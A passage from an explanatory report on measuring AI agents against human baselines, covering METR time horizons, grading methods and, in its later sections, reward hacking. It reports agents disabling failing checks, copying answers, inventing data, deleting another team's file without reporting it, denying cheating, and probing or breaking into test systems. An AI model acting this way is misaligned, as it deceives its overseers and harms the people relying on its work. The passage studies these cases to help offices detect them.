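At the 50% horizon the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*). With time in hours, an invented agent with *α* = 1.4 and *β* = 0.7 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours. It succeeds on about 80% of one-hour tasks and about 20% of 16-hour tasks. These rates are averages over many tasks, and the rate can differ greatly from one task to another. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

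The people METR times are skilled but new to the project. Unlike regular staff, they haven't had earlier conversations about the work or learned the code's conventions. METR says its human times are therefore probably longer than an expert would need in an ordinary job, and that a two-hour task is best understood as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours.

The difference can be large. *Against the METR graph*, a critical article by Witkin, cites a small comparison by METR on problems from its own code. The engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times as fast as the outside professionals. If every task in the suite showed the same gap, the invented agent's four-hour horizon would shrink to between 13 and 48 minutes, with no change in what the agent can do.

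Context may also help explain why horizons look much longer on tests than in reports from real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculated that METR-style horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios do not measure the effect of context alone, because Naam estimated the METR figures from a general index of AI ability and the companies' work differs from METR's tasks in other ways.

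The invented desk is deciding whether to move claims from its clerks to an agent, so it needs those clerks as its baseline. A temporary worker with only the written policy would be a fair match for an agent with only that policy, but the clerks also know the desk's products and unwritten rules. The desk can give the agent that information in writing before the test.

### Pay, time limits and failed attempts

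Witkin also objects to how METR paid its professionals, who earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Everyone who succeeded earned a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people took on the task. The fastest person earned a further bonus of their full rate multiplied by that average. For someone on $80 an hour and a task that takes four hours on average, being fastest is worth $320, and working an hour longer is worth $80. That person therefore earns more on average by taking an extra hour, unless it cuts their chance of being fastest by at least 25 percentage points. Witkin shows that many people had a motive to work slowly, but does not measure how much they slowed down.

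A fixed fee per case would have the opposite fault, since people could earn more by rushing. For an office, the simplest solution is to keep staff's normal pay, targets and working hours. Extra time matters as much as extra money, because a clerk with half an hour for each claim will catch mistakes they would miss on a normal shift.

Researchers must also decide how to count people who fail. METR leaves them out when it calculates human times, which makes those times too short. Suppose a fourth person gives up after 8 hours on the task that others finished in 1, 2 and 4. Counting that attempt as 8 hours raises the geometric mean from 2 hours to 2.8, and the person would presumably have needed longer than 8 hours to finish. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raises agents' horizons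 by 28% to 47%. Missing context and hourly pay have the opposite effect, making human times too long.

According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR typically had about four human attempts per task, but for 29% of its 228 tasks it had too few successes or no valid timing, so it used an expert's estimate of how long a person would take.

The time people take is also a poor guide to difficulty for some short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Reading time may partly explain why the short tasks are similarly difficult. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions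 or working out how to submit an answer.

### Witkin's criticism and METR's answer

Witkin concludes that METR's graph of rising time horizons supports no meaningful conclusions. The original version used 286 successful human attempts on 97 tasks from its main set, about three per task, and METR recruited most of the participants through its employees' professional contacts. Witkin argues that the group is too small and unrepresentative to stand in for software engineers, let alone "humans", and that their lack of relevant expertise inflated the human completion times.

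METR did not comment before the article appeared, but it had already answered part of the criticism in its original paper. It argued there that even if the measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead to agents that can do very long tasks within a decade. Multiplying every human time by the same number changes all the horizons but not how long they take to double.

Witkin replies that the errors are unlikely to be the same for every task, because expertise probably saves more time on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose outsiders and regular engineers both need one hour for a short task, but a long one takes outsiders 16 hours and regular engineers only 4. If an agent's horizon rises from the short task to the long one, it doubles four times when measured by outsiders' times but only twice when measured by engineers' times. Using the engineers' times would therefore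 make the doubling time twice as long as METR's figure.

Witkin argues that confidence intervals for the human times would be enormous. When ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty, the intervals for the agents' horizons widened by only 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Giving harder tasks to stronger people could also change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had done this. Witkin's criticism is therefore strongest against reading a horizon as the time a typical engineer would need. It is weaker against the trend in horizons, although the evidence does not rule out an error that grows with task length.

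By early 2026 METR was also running out of tasks that were hard enough. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra added that there were few long tasks and that their human times were more often guesses.

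*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, has an appendix that covers both difficulty estimation and human baselines. The update adds tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Difficulty estimates matter more for such tasks because few organisations can pay several people to spend a week on one test.

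The update also includes work that a program cannot score. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For this kind of work, the quality of what people produce is a better baseline than the time they take.

### Work records or a new trial

An office usually has thousands of past cases, which cost nothing to collect and come from normal working conditions. But its records may show only the errors that somebody noticed. Suppose that of the invented desk's 440 monthly errors, 260 underpay the customer and 180 overpay. Half of the underpaid customers complain, and none of the overpaid ones do. The complaints log then contains 130 errors, or 1.3% of cases. The agent's carefully measured error rate of 3% looks more than twice as bad, although the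 clerks' true rate is 4.4%.

The desk can avoid this by drawing past claims at random and having a grader check them against the same standard as the agent's work. This is probably the best starting point for most offices, but it has limits. A clerk may have learned something by phone that never reached the file. If specialists normally get the hard claims, their records may also show more errors than newcomers' records.

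The desk can remove both problems by running a new trial in which it assigns the same claims to clerks at random and gives everyone the same documents. But this takes staff time, and people who know they are being measured may be more careful than usual. A small trial can still be a useful check on the figures from the records.

Either way, the desk should collect the baseline before the agent starts work. Once the agent starts, clerks may see its suggestions or receive mainly the claims it could not finish, and their error rate will no longer measure how well they did their previous work.

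### What a baseline report must state

These are the details a reader needs in order to judge a human baseline, with answers for the invented desk:

| Detail | Invented desk |
|---|---|
| Who the people were, and how the desk chose them | All ten clerks: two specialists, six experienced clerks, two newcomers |
| How many people and cases | 40 claims from each clerk, 400 in all, drawn at random from one month |
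| Tools, with versions of any AI | Order database and written policy, no AI |
| Context | Clerks knew the unwritten rule on refunding postage, which the agent's instructions now include |
| Time and workload | Normal shifts, about 50 claims a day |
| Pay | Usual salary, no bonus |
| Source and date | Past claims from the month before the agent started, checked again under the agent's standard |
| Failed or unfinished cases | Claims that a clerk passed to a supervisor stay in the sample, and the report gives their number |
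| How the desk combined the results | Average over all claims, not the best clerk or the best decision |
| Result and uncertainty | 18 errors in 400 claims, or 4.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9% to 7.0%, and separate figures for simple and hard claims |

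## Grading the work

The clerks at the invented desk have now decided 400 claims, and the desk can give the same claims to the agent. A person or a program must then judge all 800 decisions against the written standard. There are four main ways to do this.

| Method | What it suits | Main cost | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmatic check: code inspects the result | Work with a definite right result, such as a refund in a database | Writing and maintaining the code | Passes faults its author did not foresee, or fails good work in an unexpected form |
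| Blind side-by-side comparison: an expert picks the better of two pieces of work | Reports, designs and other work with many good answers | Expert time for every comparison | The better piece may still be unusable |
| Rubric: a grader marks the work against a list of criteria | Work with many good answers but clear requirements | Expert time to write the criteria | Misses faults that nobody listed |
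| Automated grader: a language model gives the verdict | Large volumes, where people can check only a sample | Human verdicts to test the grader against | Makes the same kind of mistake again and again |

An office can combine grading methods. In the invented desk example, a program could check the amount and the payee while a model grades the letter to the customer against a rubric.

### Programmatic checks

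A program that checks whether the customer with the scratched lamp received $18 costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time, but it can only find the faults its author thought of.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) present the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, for people who build or use tests of AI agents, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They based it on a review of 17 such tests, faults reported by other researchers and their own experience. They applied it to ten widely used tests and found that in seven, passing did not reliably mean that the agent had done the task. Seven of the ten had faults in the tasks themselves, such as shortcuts or tasks that no agent could complete.

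In 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if the database stays the same. An agent that returns an empty answer to every task therefore scores 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. The grading program for the invented refund desk could have the same flaw. If a fifth of the test claims should be refused and the program checks only that no refund went out for them, an agent that crashes on every claim scores 20%. The program should also check for a recorded refusal, a valid reason and a reply to the customer.

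Grading by matching text can also accept wrong answers. A program that searches a letter for "$18" will accept "$180" and "we cannot refund $18". Some τ-bench tasks accept any reply that contains the right text, so an agent could pass them by copying the entire database into its reply.

Tests of computer code can also be too weak. KernelBench, in which agents write code for graphics chips, runs each program on random numbers and compares the results with those of a correct program. It varies the numbers but never the size or layout of the data, and Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. Even small grading errors can change rankings when agents' scores are close. On SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair software, wrong repairs passed on 5.2% of tasks, according to earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite. They report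 that weak tests made 24% of the top 50 places on its leaderboard wrong.

Checks can also fail good work. OSWorld tests whether agents can use a computer, and some of its checks rely on the layout of live websites. When the sites changed, 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks broke, which lowered one agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 points. Similarly, a new field in a refund desk's order database could cause a check to fail refunds that an agent handled correctly.

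The best protection is to run the checks on work of known quality before any agent takes the test. Correct solutions to every case should score 100%, and an agent that does nothing should score zero. The desk should also test an agent that approves every claim. Zhu and colleagues also recommend looking for odd patterns in the results. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut. The desk should keep the answers and the test's code out of the agent's reach, because agents can exploit a grader they can change.

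### Blind comparison by experts: GDPval

No program can decide whether a market report is good, so an expert has to judge it. Experts may find it hard to score reports out of 100 consistently from week to week. It is easier for them to compare two reports and choose the better one.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, did this on a large scale at OpenAI. Their test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, film editors and shipping clerks, in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of America's economic output. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the expert's finished work. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. At least three people reviewed each task.

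OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and used this open subset for its comparisons. Another expert from the same occupation saw the request, the files and the unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work and explained the ranking in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, which at an hour each is close to one person's working year.

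The best of the seven models in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the human expert. The study gives win rates of 39.0% for GPT-5, 35.2% for o3, 29.1% for o4-mini and 12.5% for GPT-4o. (The first version of the paper described the leading result as just over half. Patwardhan and colleagues corrected this to just under half in the version for the ICLR conference.)

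A "wins or ties" score counts every tie as a full win for the model. Suppose two equally good workers each win 40% of comparisons and tie the other 20%. Both then score 60%, so a score of 50% means the model is somewhat worse than the expert. If each tie counted as half a win, equally good workers would both score 50%.

#### How bad the losses were

A loss can mean that the work was slightly worse or that it was dangerous, so Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a set of GPT-5's losses. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In 23% of ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's.

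GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so at most about 18% of all its comparisons were bad or catastrophic losses, and at most about 2% were catastrophic. An employer would want the same figures for people, but the experts rated only the model's losses. Some of the human work that lost may also have been unfit for use. Winning a comparison doesn't show that the work was usable either, because both pieces of work may have been bad.

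Experts also judged style, layout and appearance. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on slide presentations but only 14% on plain text. The plain-text tasks come from different occupations, so appearance may explain only part of the difference. Still, telling GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly, especially its formatting, raised its win rate by five points. Good layout is part of the job in a client presentation. If it matters less for an internal memo, the graders' instructions should give it less weight there.

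#### Imperfect blinding and missing context

The experts could sometimes tell which work came from a model. Work from OpenAI's models often contained em dashes, Claude's tended to be in the first person, and Grok's occasionally included the name "Grok". The researchers removed model names from the file names but left style and content alone, since changing them would have changed the work being tested. Experts who disliked AI or were impressed by it could therefore have favoured one side without meaning to.

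An office can test its blinding by asking graders, after each verdict, to guess which piece came from the agent. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed. A refund decision is easier to blind than a report, because a program can put the agent's and the human worker's decisions into the same form and leave out the wording.

GDPval also leaves out much ordinary work. The model receives all the context at the start and delivers the result in one go, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants, ask questions and revise. The test excludes tasks that need extensive unwritten knowledge, specialised company software, personal data or communication between people. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. A high score is therefore better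 evidence that a model can complete well-defined assignments than that it can do a whole job.

#### The 2026 scores

GDPval scores have risen a lot since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported a win-or-tie rate of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) put GPT-5.5 at 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%.

OpenAI's April announcement does not state whether people or models graded this work. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes results from the public GDPval leaderboard, describes the scoring as a blind comparison by a domain expert. The poster for *GDPval* by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, shown at ICLR in 2026, also reports a top score of roughly 74% against industry experts. Experts therefore probably graded the results up to that point, but it is unclear who graded the 84.9% result. This matters because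 OpenAI also has an automated grader for these tasks, which agrees less well with experts. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a much newer model, does not include GDPval results.

Newer models do appear in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, from a firm that tests AI models. It uses the GDPval tasks but compares models with one another, then turns the results into Elo ratings like those of chess players. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, give or take 26, against a fixed 1600 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On the usual Elo scale,

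chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where *d* is the difference in rating. A lead of 266 points means that graders should prefer Opus 5.5's work about 82% of the time. The published ranking has no human entry, so it cannot show whether Opus 5.5 does better than people. Artificial Analysis calls the comparisons blind but does not state on the leaderboard who or what judges them.

### Rubrics

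A comparison shows which of two pieces of work is better, but an office often needs to know whether a piece is good enough. For that, a grader can mark it against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. For the letter about the scratched lamp, the criteria might be that it gives the amount, explains the 30% reduction, says by what date the money will arrive and promises nothing outside the policy. Graders disagree less about criteria like these than about "the letter is clear".

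Most of the effort goes into writing the criteria, before any grading starts. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes GDP.pdf, a test of reading professional documents for which experts wrote 1,275 criteria to cover 100 files, about 13 per file. For GDPval, an expert trained in rubric writing drafted each rubric, and a second expert from the task's occupation reviewed it. A model then suggested improvements, and an expert checked every revision. A refund desk can reuse the same criteria for thousands of similar claims, but a consultancy whose reports are all different would need new criteria for each.

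Adding up points can hide a serious fault. A letter that meets nine of ten criteria scores 90% even if the one it fails is giving the correct amount. The desk should therefore decide in advance which criteria a letter must meet to pass.

A rubric also doesn't penalize faults that nobody listed. A letter could meet every criterion above and still contain an invented legal deadline for complaints. Artificial Analysis addresses this in a legal test developed with Harvey, a legal AI company. A panel of three judges marks each criterion separately, but a document that meets all of them gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, meaning an important claim that the source documents do not support.

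### Automated graders and their biases

A model can apply a rubric to every letter the desk sends, which would take people too long. OpenAI built an automated grader for GDPval from GPT-5. It receives the request, the files, a rubric and two pieces of work, and picks the better piece. Patwardhan and colleagues found that it agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and they still recommend using experts to grade. The grader could not reliably handle 12 of the 220 open tasks, for reasons such as having no internet access and being able to run only one programming language.

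The grader also agreed less with experts about work from OpenAI's own stronger models. Strong models are harder for anyone to judge because their work is closer to the human's. But the grader's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with each other on work from other companies' models, which suggests that the model behind the grader matters too. The researchers link this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers, a tendency known as *self-preference*.

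Length can also distort a grade, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. On HealthBench Professional, a test of health advice, OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 as the grader and adjusts the scores for length. The adjustment doesn't correct for self-preference, which could still affect the scores because an OpenAI model is grading both GPT-6 Astra and Claude models.

A model grader can also be too lenient. WebArena, a test of using websites, includes tasks for which the right response is that no answer exists. Zhu and colleagues found that its model grader accepted an empty reply to these tasks.

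The invented desk can test for such biases by reversing the order of two letters, or padding a good letter with repetition, and checking whether the verdict changes. It can also submit an empty letter, which should fail. Using a grader from a different company than the agent's model is also sensible, although the two may still make the same mistakes.

### Agreement beyond chance

Graders can agree often and still be poor at finding errors. Suppose two graders check the same 400 claims and each marks 20 as wrong. They give the same verdict on 372 claims, or 93%. But both graders marked the same claim as wrong in only 6 cases, and each marked 14 claims as wrong that the other passed.

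The agreement looks high because most claims are fine. If each grader marked 5% of claims as wrong at random, they would still agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. A common correction, *Cohen's kappa*, measures how far the graders got beyond chance:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If two graders each pass 95% of claims, they would agree on 90.5% of claims by chance. If they actually agree on 93%, kappa is (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.26. A third grader that passes every claim would agree with either of them on 95% of claims but have a kappa of 0.

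GDPval's agreement figures also contain some luck. The study scores a verdict as 1 if the model's work is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human's is better, and

agreement = average of (1 − difference between the two scores).

When one grader picks a winner and another calls a tie, this therefore counts as half an agreement. If the two sides are evenly matched and there are no ties, chance would produce 50% agreement. The experts' 70.8% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42, and the automated grader's 65.7% to about 0.31. On these assumptions, the automated grader achieves about three quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance, which is a larger gap than the five-point difference in the raw figures suggests.

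Chance agreement is higher when one side usually wins. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, and if there were no ties, two graders guessing in those proportions would agree 78% of the time. This may partly explain why agreement was highest for the weaker models, although Patwardhan and colleagues think it was because those models' work was easier to tell from an expert's. They did not use kappa, because their scores have a middle value, but weighted versions of kappa can handle such scores.

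Disagreement between experts also limits how well anyone can test an automated grader. If every comparison had one right answer and experts made independent mistakes, 71% agreement would mean that each expert was right only about 82% of the time. Judging a model against one expert's verdicts would therefore count some of the expert's mistakes as the model's. The average verdict of several experts is a better standard, though it will still contain any mistake they share.

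### Testing an automated grader and correcting its estimate

To test its automated grader, the invented desk needs claims that people have already judged. Two people should decide independently whether each claim meets the standard, without seeing the grader's verdict, and a third should settle disagreements. These claims must be separate from any that the desk used to improve the grader's instructions. The desk can then calculate two rates:

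- the *catch rate*, *c*, is the share of bad work that the grader flags
- the *false-flag rate*, *w*, is the share of good work that it flags

Suppose the grader catches 80% of bad work and wrongly flags 10% of good work. It reviews all 10,000 of the agent's claims in a month and flags 14%. If *b* is the true share of bad work, the share it flags, *f*, is

*f* = *c* × *b* + *w* × (1 − *b*),

which rearranges to

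*b* = (*f* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*) = (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) ≈ 5.7%.

Of the 1,400 flagged claims, about 457 are wrong and 943 are fine. The grader also missed about 114 wrong claims. If it flags 17% of claims the next month, the true share of wrong claims is 0.07 / 0.70 = 10%. A three-point rise in the flag rate would therefore mean the share of wrong claims had nearly doubled.

The corrected figure depends heavily on the false-flag rate, because most claims are good. With 14% of claims flagged, a true false-flag rate of 8% instead of 10% would mean that 8.3% of claims are bad, while a rate of 12% would mean that 2.9% are. Measuring a rate of 10% to within two points takes about 860 good claims that people have checked, so a month of automated grading can look far more precise than it is. The formula can give a negative answer when the flag rate is below *w*, which is a sign that *w*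 is out of date or poorly measured.

The desk can avoid relying on old rates by having people check some of the current month's claims. Suppose they examine 200 flagged claims, chosen at random, and find 65 wrong, then examine 200 unflagged ones and find 3 wrong. The estimate weights each result by the size of its group:

0.14 × 65/200 + 0.86 × 3/200 = 4.55% + 1.29% ≈ 5.8%

The margin of error is about 1.7 points either way, compared with 2.3 for a simple random sample of 400. The grader makes the human checks more informative but does not replace them. Checking unflagged claims is essential because checks on flagged claims cannot reveal what the grader missed.

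When the desk compares the agent with its clerks, it should test the grader on work from both. Suppose the agent and the clerks each decide 10% of claims wrongly, and the grader wrongly flags 10% of correct decisions from either. The grader catches 80% of the clerks' wrong decisions but only 60% of the agent's, perhaps because it runs on a similar model and accepts the same faulty reasoning. It will then flag 17% of the clerks' claims and 15% of the agent's, so the agent will look better although the two are equally good. Using a separate catch rate for each in the formula gives an error rate of 10% for both.

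## Checking that a high score reflects real work

A grader can judge everything it checks correctly and still pass work that the agent never did. Suppose a program at the invented refund desk looks for a ticked identity-check box in each file. An agent that ticks the box without doing the check will pass. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, or cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses "cheating" for any shortcut that the rules forbid or the task should not allow, whether or not the agent means to deceive.

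### Passing without doing the task

Ticking the box falsely reports a step, but in other cases the agent's work satisfies the check without satisfying the request. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, reported an example in 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made one of a program's built-in checks fail, and it disabled the check instead. CAISI found that o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 software tasks with tricks of this kind.

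An agent can also look up the answer instead of working it out. Another OpenAI model, o3, had to repair an old version of some software, and it downloaded the current version to see how someone else had made the repair. Or an agent can invent the data it needs. One agent could not read scanned bills, so it filled a spreadsheet with plausible numbers it had made up.

A programmer who finds a published repair for a known bug should normally use it, but in CAISI's test this is cheating, because the test uses known bugs to measure how well an agent would repair bugs that nobody has fixed yet. The invented desk has the same problem when it tests its agent on past claims. An agent that reads how clerks settled similar claims may be doing good work, but one that opens the clerk's decision on the claim it is deciding has copied the answer. The desk should hide the clerks' decisions on the test claims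 and write down which sources the agent may use.

### What invalid passes do to a score

Suppose an agent passes 80% of its cases, and a review finds that 16% of those passes are invalid. Then

share truly done = pass rate × (1 − invalid share of passes) = 0.80 × 0.84 ≈ 67%.

The agent has failed to do a third of the work, not a fifth. (Subtracting 16 from 80 would give 64%, which is wrong because the 16% is a share of the passes, not of all cases.)

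The 80% is invented, but the 16% comes from METR's assessment of leading agents in February and March 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate on software tasks that take people more than eight hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the illegitimate successes as runs in which the agent had hacked the test or otherwise cheated.

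The share can be much higher. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 security puzzles each, with internet access and no instruction about cheating. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, so they solved only 26.1% of the puzzles cleanly. Three models had identical scores and very different records:

| Model | Puzzles passed, of 23 | Passed without cheating | Passed without cheating after an instruction not to cheat |
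|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 |

Each model tried each puzzle once under each instruction, so a difference of two or three puzzles may be luck, but the jump from 8 to 20 is too large for that. Opus 4.8 could evidently solve most of the puzzles it had cheated on. An agent that produces an invalid pass may therefore still be able to do the task properly. A manager who finds many invalid passes should try clearer instructions before giving up on the agent.

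How the analyst scores an invalid pass also matters. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. The estimate was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with the cheating runs left out, and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, and the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. For an office that wants to know how much work gets done, an invalid pass is a failure. The report should also give the number of invalid passes, so that readers can see how much the result depends on how they were scored.

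### How common it is now

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI for safety and security, launched the widest recent comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the high end of the range, with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

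In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. The agent would have passed a check that measured only free space.

Small differences in the ranking mean little. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy.

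Cheating also happens outside tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. Of these, 24 come from public documents, and METR believes most of those happened in real use. A list of incidents can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many runs had no incident.

### Why the rates do not carry over to another workplace

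The published figures measure different things:

| Source | Work | What counts as cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Software tasks of more than eight hours | Exploiting faults in the test, or using a method the task disallows | At least 16% of apparent successes |
| Gray Swan | 25 scenarios of ordinary tasks | Tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of the task, or crossing a boundary | 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model |
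| Kouremetis and colleagues | 23 security puzzles | Looking up solutions, or searching the test's own system for the answer | 37.1% of passes; attempts in 33.0% of runs |

Measured rates of cheating vary widely even on a single test. Kouremetis and colleagues took their puzzles from Cybench, where earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of all runs and 3.4% of successful ones. They attribute their higher rate partly to their broader definition, which includes failed attempts, and partly to the lack of any instruction against cheating. Omitting that instruction is open to criticism, since the models were allowed to search the web and had not been told not to look for solutions. A plain request to solve the puzzles legitimately cut attempts from 33.0% of runs to 18.6%, and a list of forbidden actions with a threat of automatic failure cut them to 8.5%.

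The work an agent sees from other agents may matter even more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When the instructions promised to accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33% of agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". An office whose agents can read past cases should therefore remove invalid work from the files, not just mark it as wrong.

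Task difficulty also affects how often agents cheat. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them, or to appear to finish them. A refund desk with mostly simple claims may see far less cheating than METR did, but an agent with a low rate on Gray Swan's tracker could still exploit a badly designed check there. Published rates can help a manager choose which agents to try, but measuring the rate at the desk requires the desk's own records.

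### Checks a manager can run

Asking the agent whether it cheated is the easiest check, but it is unreliable. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading the reasoning that models write while they work was not enough either, because it often contained no mention of the cheating.

Reading the full record of what the agent did, including every search, file and tool call, is better. None of the agents in METR's 44 incidents effectively erased the evidence from their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all, though these are only the incidents that somebody noticed. The invented desk could draw 100 passed claims at random and have someone compare each record with the written standard. If 16 turn out to be invalid, the 95% confidence interval for the invalid share is about 10% to 24%. With a pass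 rate of 80%, that means about 60% to 72% of all claims were truly done. If none of the 100 are invalid, the invalid share could still be as high as 3%.

Long records are tiring to read. A model can help, but Kouremetis and colleagues found that theirs overlooked cheating in records of more than 100 messages. They added a program that searched for suspicious commands, asked the model to look again wherever the two disagreed, and left unresolved cases to a person. METR also combines automatic and manual flags, and several people review each flagged run before it changes a score. People need to check the flags because automatic readers raise many false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which models caught about 98% of the cheating in agents' logs but raised about three false alarms for every two real catches.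 In an office where cheating is rarer, false alarms would make up an even larger share of the flags.

A record can look orderly even when it contains invented facts. The desk can find invented facts by giving some claims to a clerk who works from the original documents and has not seen the agent's decision. A third person should settle each mismatch, because the clerk may be the one who is wrong. Clerks at the desk get 4.4% of claims wrong, so about four mismatches would appear in 100 redone claims even if the agent were perfect. The desk can also have the agent redo a case with one fact changed. If the scratched lamp cost $80 instead of $60, the 30% refund should rise from $18 to $24. An agent that still pays $18 has probably copied the amount from somewhere.

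Some checks should be hidden from the agent. If it passes 95% of the checks it can see but only 80% of equally difficult hidden ones, it is probably tailoring its work to the visible checks. The desk could also include a few impossible claims, such as a refund for an order that does not exist. The agent should report the problem, so if it reports success, that report is false. The desk should run these tests in a sealed copy of the system. AISI once accidentally gave a model an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems. The attempt set off a security alert.

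An office should also store its logs where the agent cannot change them. Gans and Holden (2026) argue in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that even rare random audits can deter cheating, provided that the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent cannot learn in advance which cases the auditor will pick. They discuss an incident in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI security test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of these agents already had the answers. They kept going because they wrongly expected a check on how they had got them, and they looked for ways to defeat it.

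The last check is to track what happens to cases after they are decided. Suppose the invented desk's grading program passes 97% of the agent's decisions and 96% of the clerks'. Over the next 60 days, supervisors reverse 25 of every 1,000 passed decisions by the agent and 10 of every 1,000 by the clerks. The program is apparently accepting something in the agent's work that it should not, and the desk can look for it in the reversed claims. The comparison is fair only if both groups handle the same mix of claims and their decisions are tracked for the same 60 days. Since overpaid customers rarely complain, the desk should also compare refunds with a source that neither the customer nor the agent controls, such as the warehouse's count of returned goods.

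An agent can pass every check without cheating and still do poor work, so a gap between scores and outcomes does not prove cheating. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when the scoring covers the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

### People game targets too

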